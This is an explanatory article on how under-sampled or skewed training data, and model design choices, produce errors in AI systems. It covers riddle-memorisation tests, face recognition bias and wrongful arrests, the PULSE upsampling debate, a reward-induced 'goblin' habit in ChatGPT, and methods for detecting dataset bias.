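*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a newer test of the same kind with different puzzles. It took 30 riddles, including the one about the cowboy, and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. A hundred people answered 50.5 percent of the real riddles correctly and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 percent came from looking for a trick.

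The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving each model the first 40 percent of each riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A difference in difficulty between the two versions would not easily explain this pattern.

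All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though the drops varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and was right 91 percent of the time across original and altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops. As in *CounterCount*, the models answered without extended reasoning. *Phantom Recall* reports that prompting models to think step by step reliably helped but didn't close the gap. Current models would therefore probably score above 50.7 percent with extended reasoning, though perhaps still lower than on the original riddles.

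## What happens when the under-sampled category is a group of people?

A model trained on few pictures of a group of people may describe them wrongly, fail to recognise them or mistake one of them for another. Most of the evidence comes from tests that harm nobody, but police have also arrested people after face recognition software wrongly matched them to someone else, and some spent months in jail. It is harder to show that a lack of training pictures caused those matches.

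### A bridegroom labelled as chain mail

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined where the pictures in two widely used training sets came from. They used clues such as web addresses and nearby text to identify the country for about 2 million of the roughly 9 million pictures in Open Images, released in 2016, and for a smaller share of those in ImageNet.

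| Country | Share of Open Images sample (%) | Share of ImageNet sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 45 |
| India | 2 | 2.1 |
| China | 1 | 1 |

India and China are home to more than a third of the world's people, and the United States to about 4 percent. Pictures with a traceable location may differ from the rest, so each country's exact share of the pictures is uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

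Shares this small leave very few examples in each class. The ImageNet model in the study was trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. If the bridegroom pictures came from the same mix of countries as ImageNet as a whole, about 540 were from the United States and 25 were from India. A model that misclassified all 25 could still classify about 98 percent of the class correctly, so training would do little to correct those errors.

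To see how much this mattered, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community they identified with. Models trained on either collection were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard tests. The ImageNet model often labelled them as chain mail, a kind of armour, and sometimes as cloth, academic gowns or vestments.

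A wrong base rate for bridegrooms can't explain this. An Indian bridegroom may look quite different from an American one, so adding more American weddings to the training data wouldn't do much to help the model recognize bridegrooms in Hyderabad.

When the researchers mapped which parts of each picture had influenced the label, the map highlighted the man's face in every case they checked. This was odd, since the clothes seem the obvious cause of the confusion and most of the wrong labels were for clothing. The model may have relied on faces more than anyone expected, or such maps may be a poor guide to what a model uses.

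Some of the classes were also American. People in Hyderabad struggled to find anyone from their own community for labels such as "infielder", a baseball position, and "Captain America". The problem is in the model's list of labels, so adding more pictures from India wouldn't fix it.

In a second test, with web pictures from 15 countries, the Open Images model gave consistently high scores to American bridegrooms, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied much more. For some other classes, scores hardly differed between countries. The true differences may be larger, because the researchers found the pictures with an image classifier, which left out any bridegrooms it didn't recognise.

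Shankar and colleagues measured the scores of models from 2017 and didn't report harm to anyone in the pictures. The problem seems to have persisted, though, given the 2024 finding, cited in *FineVision*, that keeping only English text makes models worse at understanding other cultures.

### Errors by sex and skin type

The best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), began with benchmarks, the collections of faces researchers used to measure how well their software worked. It classified the people in them by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale dermatologists use. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2 percent of another, Adience.

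A benchmark like this can hide a serious fault. Imagine software that gets the gender wrong for 1 percent of lighter-skinned people and 20 percent of darker-skinned people. Its overall error rate would be 3.6 percent with Adience's mix of skin types, but 10.5 percent with equal numbers of the two groups.

So the researchers built their own test set, much more evenly balanced by sex and skin type. It had 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. They ran it through three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female.

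All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 percent, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. But dark skin alone didn't produce a high error rate. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), two of the services did best on lighter-skinned men, but the third did best on darker-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru measured skew in public benchmarks and errors in commercial services, which may have been trained on entirely different pictures. The companies' training sets may well have had the same skew, but the study doesn't establish that.

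The design of the test set also makes the cause harder to identify. Half the countries are Nordic and half are African, so skin type largely varies with country, as do hairstyles and the lighting in official portraits. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis that concluded skin type had little effect on these classifiers' answers. Darker-skinned women face the same errors whatever the cause, but the cause affects which fix would work.

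### How a shortage of faces can cause false matches

Police use a different kind of software, face recognition, which compares two pictures and gives them a similarity score. A score above some threshold counts as a match. The software can miss a person by scoring two pictures of them too low, or produce a false match by scoring pictures of two different people too high.

Under-sampling squirrels made a model miss them, but under-sampling a group of people can make face recognition software produce more false matches for that group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches become more common when the software's scores run higher for one group than for others, which can happen when the training set has too few pictures of that group. This is probably because the model has had too few examples to learn to tell members of the group apart, a difficulty the volunteers who checked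 ImageNet also had with ferrets.

Misses depend much more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave too little detail in a dark-skinned face, and overexposure can do the same to a fair one. A camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people from an awkward angle. A better camera would deal with the cause, though better training data might also help a model recognize people in bad pictures.

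A system normally uses the same threshold for everybody, so if its scores are generally higher for one group, that group gets more false matches and fewer misses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases misses.

### Up to 200 times as many false matches

According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to start measuring differences between groups in face recognition. NIST's first large study, published in December 2019, used 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. NIST has continued to test new software since.

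NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test that searches a database of about 350,000 people for others who aren't in it, so any match is false. In one example, women born in East Asia got a false match about 200 times as often as women born in Eastern Europe. In another, women born in West Africa got one about 19 times as often. But one algorithm kept every group's rate within three times the rate for East European women, so the much larger differences are avoidable.

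Part of the difference comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore compares her with about 3.4 times as many women from her own group as a search for an East European woman does. If false matches rise in proportion, this accounts for a factor of 3.4 and leaves a factor of about 60. West African women are compared with fewer women from their own group, so the 19-fold difference understates how much more likely the software is to confuse two of them. With equal numbers in the database, the difference would be about 50-fold.

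These adjustments are rough, since NIST warns that such scaling isn't valid for some software. Still, the make-up of the database seems to explain only a small part of the larger ratio. The rest comes from how well the software tells people apart. That could reflect its training set, but NIST tests finished algorithms, so it can't measure how much the training set contributes.

### Searching the UK's police photographs

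British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the face-search software, which is made by Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. Differences in group size therefore couldn't distort the results as they did in NIST's test. The table shows how often the software found the right person at a strict threshold of 0.9, and how often it gave a false match at two looser thresholds.

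| Group | Right person found at 0.9 (%) | False match at 0.8 (%) | False match at 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 | 5.3 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 83.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| White men | 90.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |

At 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed 17 percent of the Black men. At 0.8, it found 99 percent of people overall, but one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else. The false-match rate also varied with age. At 0.8, it was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

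The ratios between groups are easy to misread. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5 percent for Black people and 0.04 percent for white people, or about 140 times as high for Black people. But the standard error of the figure for white people is as large as the figure itself, so the true ratio could be very different. At 0.7, the ratio was only about 4, although the gap was 39 percentage points instead of 5. Someone could therefore make the software look better or worse by choosing the threshold and whether to report the ratio or the gap.

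The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police use. On the laboratory's pictures, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false matches appeared. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

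A group with a high false-match rate won't necessarily get most of the false matches. The laboratory worked out who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. In the arrest figures it used, white men made up 69 percent of arrests, Asian men 7 percent and Black women 1 percent. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would make up 29 percent of the wrong candidates, Asian men 27 percent and Black women 9 percent. Black women's share of the wrong candidates would be about nine times their share of arrests, but white men would still be the largest group.

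These test results don't show how many innocent people police have investigated. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every match, but the laboratory didn't test how well they do it. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to look into this.

### The same photographs with other software

Bad lighting is unlikely to be the only reason the software missed so many Black men. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and showed them facing the camera, and a second test using the same pictures had much better results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested software intended for a new Home Office service. That software put the right person first in all 3,513 searches for someone in the database. Over a range of thresholds, it had no misses and no false matches in any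 group.

The laboratory had to use unsuitable settings to find differences. When it made the threshold strict enough to miss 5 percent of people, the software missed 9.8 percent of the Black women and 4.7 percent of the Black men. Cognitec's software missed Black men more often than Black women. The photographs were the same, so the software must have caused at least part of the difference between the two results. The two companies may have used different training data, different methods or both.

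Outdated software is another possible cause. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. Accuracy in general has also improved a lot, and slides by NIST's Grother list the use of old algorithms as a risk. People who keep using an old version don't benefit from a better training set in the new one.

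Software that scores perfectly on clear photographs may do worse on blurred security footage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a harder test, with video of volunteers walking past cameras on London streets. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the software recognised 86 percent of the white men on its watchlist, the lowest rate for any group, and 94 percent of the Black men, the highest. The recognition rate varied slightly more by place and day of filming, from 84 to 93 percent.

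The laboratory judged the software equitable at a setting of 55 but not at 50, where false alerts differed significantly between groups. Only three volunteers, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, set off a false alert at 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000 people. That is too few to show whether the groups differ, and a larger test might have found a difference at the same setting.

False alerts from live systems are rare in actual use. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 10 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were false. That is about one in 200 alerts, or three false alerts for every million faces scanned.

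### People arrested after a false match

In the United States, the harm to individuals is well documented. After a man bought a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, in April 2025, investigators ran a picture of the seller through face recognition, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

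NIST warns that a similarity score like the "85 percent" can't be read as a probability, though it may have sounded like one. Developers choose their own scales, and a high score doesn't reflect how many people the software searched or how many of them look alike.

Facial recognition mismatches have led to other arrests. Police in North Dakota had Angela Lipps arrested in Tennessee for bank fraud, though her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. She lost her house and her car. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the suspect in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant.

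The Federation counted at least nine such wrongful arrests by March 2026. Reason reports that by June, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued over some of them, had counted at least 15 since 2019. Both counts include only publicly known cases, so they are minimums and can't be used to calculate a rate.

An arrest also doesn't show why the software matched two faces. The training set may have had too few people who looked like the suspect, the footage may have been too grainy, or the two people may look alike. Any large database contains lookalikes, so some false matches would remain even with a perfectly balanced training set. The arrests and what people lost because of them are facts, but the link between these arrests and under-sampling is an inference from tests like NIST's.

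Police can stop a false match from becoming an arrest, but one common check, the photo lineup, is less reliable than it seems. In Richardson's case, a lineup was the only other investigative step that Reason could identify. The ACLU argues that lineups are unreliable after a face search because the software picks someone who resembles the culprit. The other people in the lineup are chosen to resemble the person the software picked, so a witness may well choose the same wrong face.

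In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a lawsuit proceed against a detective accused of relying only on a face match. The man he arrested, Alain Vizcay Osorio, hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the allegedly fraudulent check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

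The case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, connects harm to particular groups more directly. The chain used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, banned some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators barred the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulators noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. A training set with too few Black and Asian faces would produce this pattern, but so could worse cameras or worse watchlist pictures in those stores.

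## Is the data the only cause?

In June 2020, a program for sharpening photographs of faces turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. AI researchers then argued about whether the training data was to blame and whether that was the right question. Later experiments suggest that the data was a large part of the cause, but the way people build and train a model also affects which mistakes it makes.

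### How the program chose a face

The program came from Duke University, and *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. It takes a tiny picture of a face, sometimes only 16 pixels wide, and makes a sharp one up to 1,024 pixels wide. Many different faces look identical at 16 pixels, so nobody can recover the original. PULSE instead searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce until it finds one that matches the tiny picture when shrunk.

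Earlier programs often tried to minimise the squared error of each pixel. Menon and colleagues explain that this measure favours the average of all the faces that would fit, which is a blur. Suppose that 80 of 100 fitting faces have light skin and 20 have dark skin. An averaging program would produce a blurred face with a skin colour somewhere in between. A program that picks one of the 100 at random would produce a light-skinned face four times out of five, and it would look like a real photograph. PULSE's approach therefore produced sharper pictures, which also made its mistakes more convincing.

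### LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said StyleGAN had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

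Gebru had just given a conference tutorial on the subject. According to VentureBeat, its main message was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. She thought many people had understood that datasets should be more diverse and then stopped there.

LeCun answered that he had never said data was the only cause. In tweets collected by The Gradient, he listed five causes of bias: the data, the features a model uses, its architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. He had claimed that the data caused the bias in PULSE. He also thought data was the main cause in most modern systems, because they learn their own features from raw pictures, whereas older systems relied on features that people had designed. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to show a model every category equally often during training.

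Several researchers still disagreed. One replied that balancing the categories is itself a choice about the algorithm. Another, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued that a program trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, while minimising absolute error might make more people look black. In a simple case, absolute error gives the lighter result instead. If 80 fitting faces have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 20 have 0.3, the average, 0.7, minimises squared error, and the median, 0.8, minimises absolute error. But he was right that changing the error measure can change the result even when the data stays the same.

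LeCun and Gebru were also partly answering different questions. He was explaining why the faces came out white, while she was talking about harm, which depends on what people do with a system. More faces in a training set wouldn't stop a detective from arresting someone based only on a face match.

### Was he right about PULSE?

In its first statement, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the PULSE team said the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data but that there could be other factors. The team then tested some of these. Neither changing the region of StyleGAN's possible faces that PULSE searched nor starting the search from many random points made any apparent difference. The search found a matching face for 79.2 percent of Black people and 83.4 percent of white people, too small a gap to explain the problem.

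That left StyleGAN, whose faces were 72.6 percent white and 10.1 percent Black in an analysis cited by Menon and colleagues. However, a skewed generator doesn't prove that its training data was equally skewed. Fabian Offert writes in *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* that the training pictures were more diverse than PULSE's results suggest. He reports that two researchers suggested the cause was mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of picture it learned from.

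Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE and four other methods on two sets of faces. One set had seven racial groups of roughly equal size. The other, drawn from the first, was more than 80 percent white, like a widely used collection of celebrity faces. They then used each method to sharpen 1,400 new faces, 200 from each group. The table shows how often a classifier gave the sharpened face a different race label from the original.

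| Method | Trained on mostly white faces (%) | Trained on balanced faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65 | 59 |
| pSp | 56 | 37 |
| fair-pSp | 46 | 30 |
| Posterior Sampling | 33 | 31 |
| DDRM | 68 | 36 |

Balanced data helped every method, but the choice of method mattered as much. With DDRM, balancing the data cut the error from 68 to 36 percent. Switching to Posterior Sampling, which was designed with fairness in mind, cut it to 33 percent even with the skewed data, although the faces tended to be blurry.

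The researchers also gave PULSE pictures so small and so heavily averaged that they held no useful information about race. After training on mostly white faces, PULSE turned nearly all of these pictures into white faces, as LeCun would have predicted. Training on a racially balanced set changed the bias without removing it: almost all the faces PULSE produced were Southeast Asian or Latino, and none were white. DDRM and Posterior Sampling came much closer to equal shares of each race when trained on the balanced data, though both still produced too few Black faces.

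The comparison isn't perfect. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra pictures, since the balanced set had about 87,000 and the skewed one about 20,000. The classifier that assigned the labels is also right only about 71 percent of the time on faces like these, although the researchers used only originals that it had labelled correctly. Still, the data seems to have mattered a great deal in PULSE, as LeCun said, though it wasn't the whole explanation, as his critics argued.

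### Choices that hurt rare cases

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that bias can come from a model's design as well as its data. She writes that some designs do more harm than others, and that changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. According to a summary by the research organisation FinRegLab, she also doubts that better data could completely solve the problem, because real data is messy and nobody can list in advance every feature that might cause bias.

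Compression is one such design choice. Engineers often shrink a model so that it runs on a phone, for instance by deleting most of its adjustable values. Before 2021, Hooker and colleagues had found that this hardly changed overall accuracy but increased errors on a small set of examples, often of rare kinds. Engineers who check only overall accuracy could miss this. If 100 of 10,000 test pictures are of a rare kind, and accuracy on those alone falls from 80 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

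Differential privacy can have a similar effect. It limits how much any one training example can influence a model, so that outsiders can't work out whose data is in the training set. Thousands of pictures of a common kind can still strongly influence the model together, but a handful of rare ones may not. How long a model is trained can also affect accuracy for under-represented groups, according to FinRegLab's summary.

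The inverted-colour experiments by Hall and colleagues show why training length could matter. Early in training, the model was already accurate on pictures that followed the usual link between inversion and the right answer, but its accuracy on the exceptions was very low and rose much more slowly. Stopping training early to save money therefore reduces accuracy mostly on the exceptions. More training didn't always help, though, since amplification rose again slightly near the end.

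Medium-sized models amplified the link least, as did models with moderate weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's adjustable values small. The weight decay that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so tuning only for accuracy would have produced more amplification than necessary.

When the researchers varied the amount of data but kept its proportions the same, more pictures always made the model more accurate but didn't always reduce amplification. A model trained on very few pictures amplified less, perhaps because it memorised chance details instead of learning the link.

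The models in these experiments sorted small pictures into two classes, so the best settings won't carry over to a large commercial model. The data was also still a cause, since there was no amplification when inversion had no link with the answer. Hooker's argument depends on the data too, because a compressed model can lose accuracy on rare groups only if some groups are rare. The skew in the data and the design of the model cause the harm together, and people can reduce it by changing either one.

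### A habit that came from a reward

A model can also pick up a strange habit that has little to do with how often something appeared in its original data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in metaphors. The increase was even larger by GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A surplus of goblins in the training text, which the giraffe case might suggest as the cause, should have produced mentions in all kinds of conversation.

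The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explains some of the goblins. Reinforcement learning explains the rest. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for those that didn't.

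OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in that personality's answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

Part of the reason may be that OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and noticed similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These mentions were probably so common because of how OpenAI had rewarded earlier models. Anyone who had counted only the examples would have concluded that the data was the cause, which was true of GPT-5.5 in a sense, but would have missed the role of those rewards.

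OpenAI was investigating its own product, and it gives relative increases without the base rate, so it isn't clear how often users saw goblins mentioned. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models rarely mention goblins, it will be hard to tell which change had more effect.

### Which proportions would be right?

Even when the data is clearly at fault, someone has to decide what it should have looked like. The machine learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux points out that no correction suits every use. There are at least three targets: the proportions in the world, the proportions in the pictures the model will receive, and whatever proportions make errors equally common for every class or group.

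Imagine two giraffe detectors. One checks pictures from fixed cameras in a Kenyan reserve, where 20 percent of pictures contain a giraffe. The other helps people search their photo albums on a phone sold in Norway, where 1 picture in 10,000 does. (Both figures are invented.)

Training data that matched the world's proportions would contain far more cattle than giraffes. This would suit neither the reserve, whose cameras may hardly ever photograph cattle, nor Norwegians, who probably photograph their children more than either animal.

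A detector works much better for the reserve when its training pictures match the ones it will be used on. Suppose the rangers train one on 10,000 of their own pictures, 2,000 of which contain a giraffe. A new picture then shows a dappled shape that is 60 times as likely to appear in a picture with a giraffe as in one without. The shape raises the odds of a giraffe from the base rate of 0.25 to 15, a probability of 94 percent, so "giraffe" is a sensible answer.

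If the phone company uses the same training set, its detector will also give a shape like that a 94 percent probability of being a giraffe. With Norwegian base rates, the right probability is 0.6 percent. The training set is sound for the reserve, but for the phone it has 2,000 times too many giraffes. It probably also lacks snow, birch trunks and toy giraffes, and correcting the base rate wouldn't fix that.

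The phone company can't copy the proportions in its users' albums either, because 10,000 of their pictures would contain about one giraffe, and the model needs many more to learn what a giraffe looks like. Balancing the categories, as LeCun advises, would supply them, but the best mix for learning to recognise something can misrepresent how often it turns up. The model would learn that half of all pictures contain a giraffe. Evidence with a strength of only 2 would then give a probability of 67 percent, when the right figure is 33 percent in the reserve and 0.02 percent on the phone.

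How serious a mistake would be also matters. Varoquaux gives the example of self-driving cars, whose training data contains very few accidents. Developers sometimes add simulated ones, deliberately making the data less like typical driving, because safety in bad situations matters so much.

The third target, equal error rates, can also suit one detector and not the other. Suppose a detector is wrong about 5 percent of pictures with a giraffe and 5 percent of pictures without one:

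| In 10,000 pictures | Kenyan reserve | Norwegian phone |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a giraffe | 2,000 | 1 |
| Giraffes found | 1,900 | About 1 |
| False reports | 400 | About 500 |

In the reserve, 83 percent of the reports are right. On the phone, a search for giraffes returns about 500 wrong pictures for each right one. The phone's users would be better off with very unequal error rates. If the detector missed 30 percent of giraffes but made a false report on only 1 in 100,000 other pictures, a search of a million pictures would return 70 of the 100 giraffe pictures and about 10 wrong ones.

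Equal error rates make more sense as a target for groups within a class. Suppose calves appear in 5 percent of the reserve's giraffe pictures, and the detector misses 40 percent of the calves but only 2 percent of the adults. It misses 3.9 percent of giraffes overall, which may be fine for estimating the size of the herd but not for finding out how many calves survive. The rangers would want calves to make up a larger share of the training pictures than of the herd.

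The case is stronger with people, because darker-skinned people in a mostly white country need face software to work as much as anyone else does, even if the training set accurately reflects their small share of the population.

A program can be biased even if its error rate is the same for every group, as a hypothetical case in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' paper shows. Suppose a program like PULSE sharpens 100 faces from each of seven racial groups, one of them white, and gets the race wrong for half of each group. If every wrong result from the six nonwhite groups is a white face, half of the 700 finished faces are white instead of a seventh.

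## How can the skew be found and corrected?

After deciding which proportions suit a use, a developer must measure how far the training set departs from them. Most remedies then take little compute, but each depends on information that can be hard to get, such as which cases are missing, how often a thing appears in users' pictures, or which group each training picture belongs to.

### Guessing which collection a picture came from

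If two picture collections were fair samples of the same world, nobody should be able to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with 12 collections, including ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each and used it to predict which collection new pictures came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing.

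Some of the collections had different purposes, so the researchers repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five of them. The classifier still got 61 percent right, against 20 percent for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with much larger collections: YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million from across the web) and DataComp (a billion from Common Crawl). A modern classifier named the right source for 84.7 percent of new pictures, where guessing would get 33.3 percent. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent. As a check, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection, and the classifier did no better than guessing on new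 pictures, as expected.

They tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a pool of six, and accuracy was above 80 percent in 16 of them. The other four are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. So the classifier does seem to respond to where and how people gathered the pictures.

### What gives a picture away

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from the pictures and retrained the classifier on what was left. It scored 82.0 percent with whole pictures, 73.2 percent with only the outlines of objects, 63.8 percent with a one-sentence machine-written caption instead of the picture, and 48.5 percent with only the picture's average colour. YFCC's pictures are darker and show more outdoor scenes, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

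*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) attributes much of the accuracy to picture size. Small pictures are common in DataComp and larger ones in CC, and resizing them all to one standard size leaves faint traces of their original size. When given 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide, trained classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture before enlarging it to the standard size cut accuracy from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent. Liu and He had tried to rule out such traces by blurring the pictures, adding noise or lowering the resolution. Accuracy stayed between 68 and 81 percent, but those changes may not have removed the traces.

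Saleknia and Sabokrou also had a program sort the pictures into three groups by content, without telling it which collection each picture came from. The groups matched the collections for only 46.95 percent of the pictures. They conclude that the collections differ in content much less than Liu and He's figure suggests.

That seems right, but the sorting probably understates the difference. A program that sorts by content may separate beaches from kitchens but miss that one collection has three times as many giraffes as another. The caption result is also hard to attribute to picture size, because captions are only text, although a captioning model might describe small pictures more vaguely.

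A bigger limitation for model developers is that the test can show that two collections differ, but not which is closer to what users photograph. It also can't detect a surplus of giraffes that both collections share. A more useful version would compare the training set with a sample of users' pictures, all prepared in the same way. The developer could then look at the pictures that the classifier assigns most confidently to either set, as Torralba and Efros did with the cars.

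### Counting things, and testing where people use the model

Counting the objects in the pictures shows how collections differ. This is easy with COCO, which is labelled, but harder with web collections, which have no labels. Zeng and colleagues ran recognition models over unlabelled pictures to find the objects that set each collection apart. Tools such as REVISE and Google's Know Your Data automate parts of this work.

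A recognition model's count includes its own mistakes, so a model that reports giraffes that aren't there will overcount them. Counting words in captions undercounts ordinary things, because people don't mention them. It also helps to count combinations, such as sheep on grass, because the total number of sheep doesn't show whether all of them are on grass.

Counting can't show how much a skew matters, though, and testing on more pictures from the same collection can hide the problem. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that classifiers could name an object more often than chance from a small, apparently blank patch of background. Pictures of the same class had evidently been taken in similar ways, especially in collections photographed in a laboratory.

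Torralba and Efros measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on datasets it wasn't trained on. They trained six versions of a classifier to find pictures with cars, each on a different dataset. The versions averaged 53.4 out of 100 on new pictures from their own dataset and 27.5 on pictures from the others. One version found cars only in the dataset it was trained on.

A developer can find the skew by testing the model on a random sample of the pictures people will actually give it. The sample often needn't be large. In 400 random photographs from the city park, about 20 would contain a squirrel. If the model missed 12 of those, its true miss rate would probably be between 40 and 80 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but enough to show that something is wrong. The developer has to choose the photographs at random, because pictures from complaints or a keyword search would have their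 own skew.

### Collecting the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to add the pictures that the training set lacks, such as sheep indoors and hills without sheep. VQA v2 did this for question answering by pairing similar pictures that have different answers to the same question. The equivalent remedy for captions is to change the instructions given to annotators.

The standard test for this and several other remedies is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. There are 4,795 training pictures. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses the dataset to study how a regulator might license models, gives the make-up:

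| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 73% | 4% |
| Waterbird | 1% | 22% |

A model that ignored the bird and went by the background would be right about 95 percent of these pictures. It would be wrong about every waterbird on land, but there are only 56 of those. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it does worst on.

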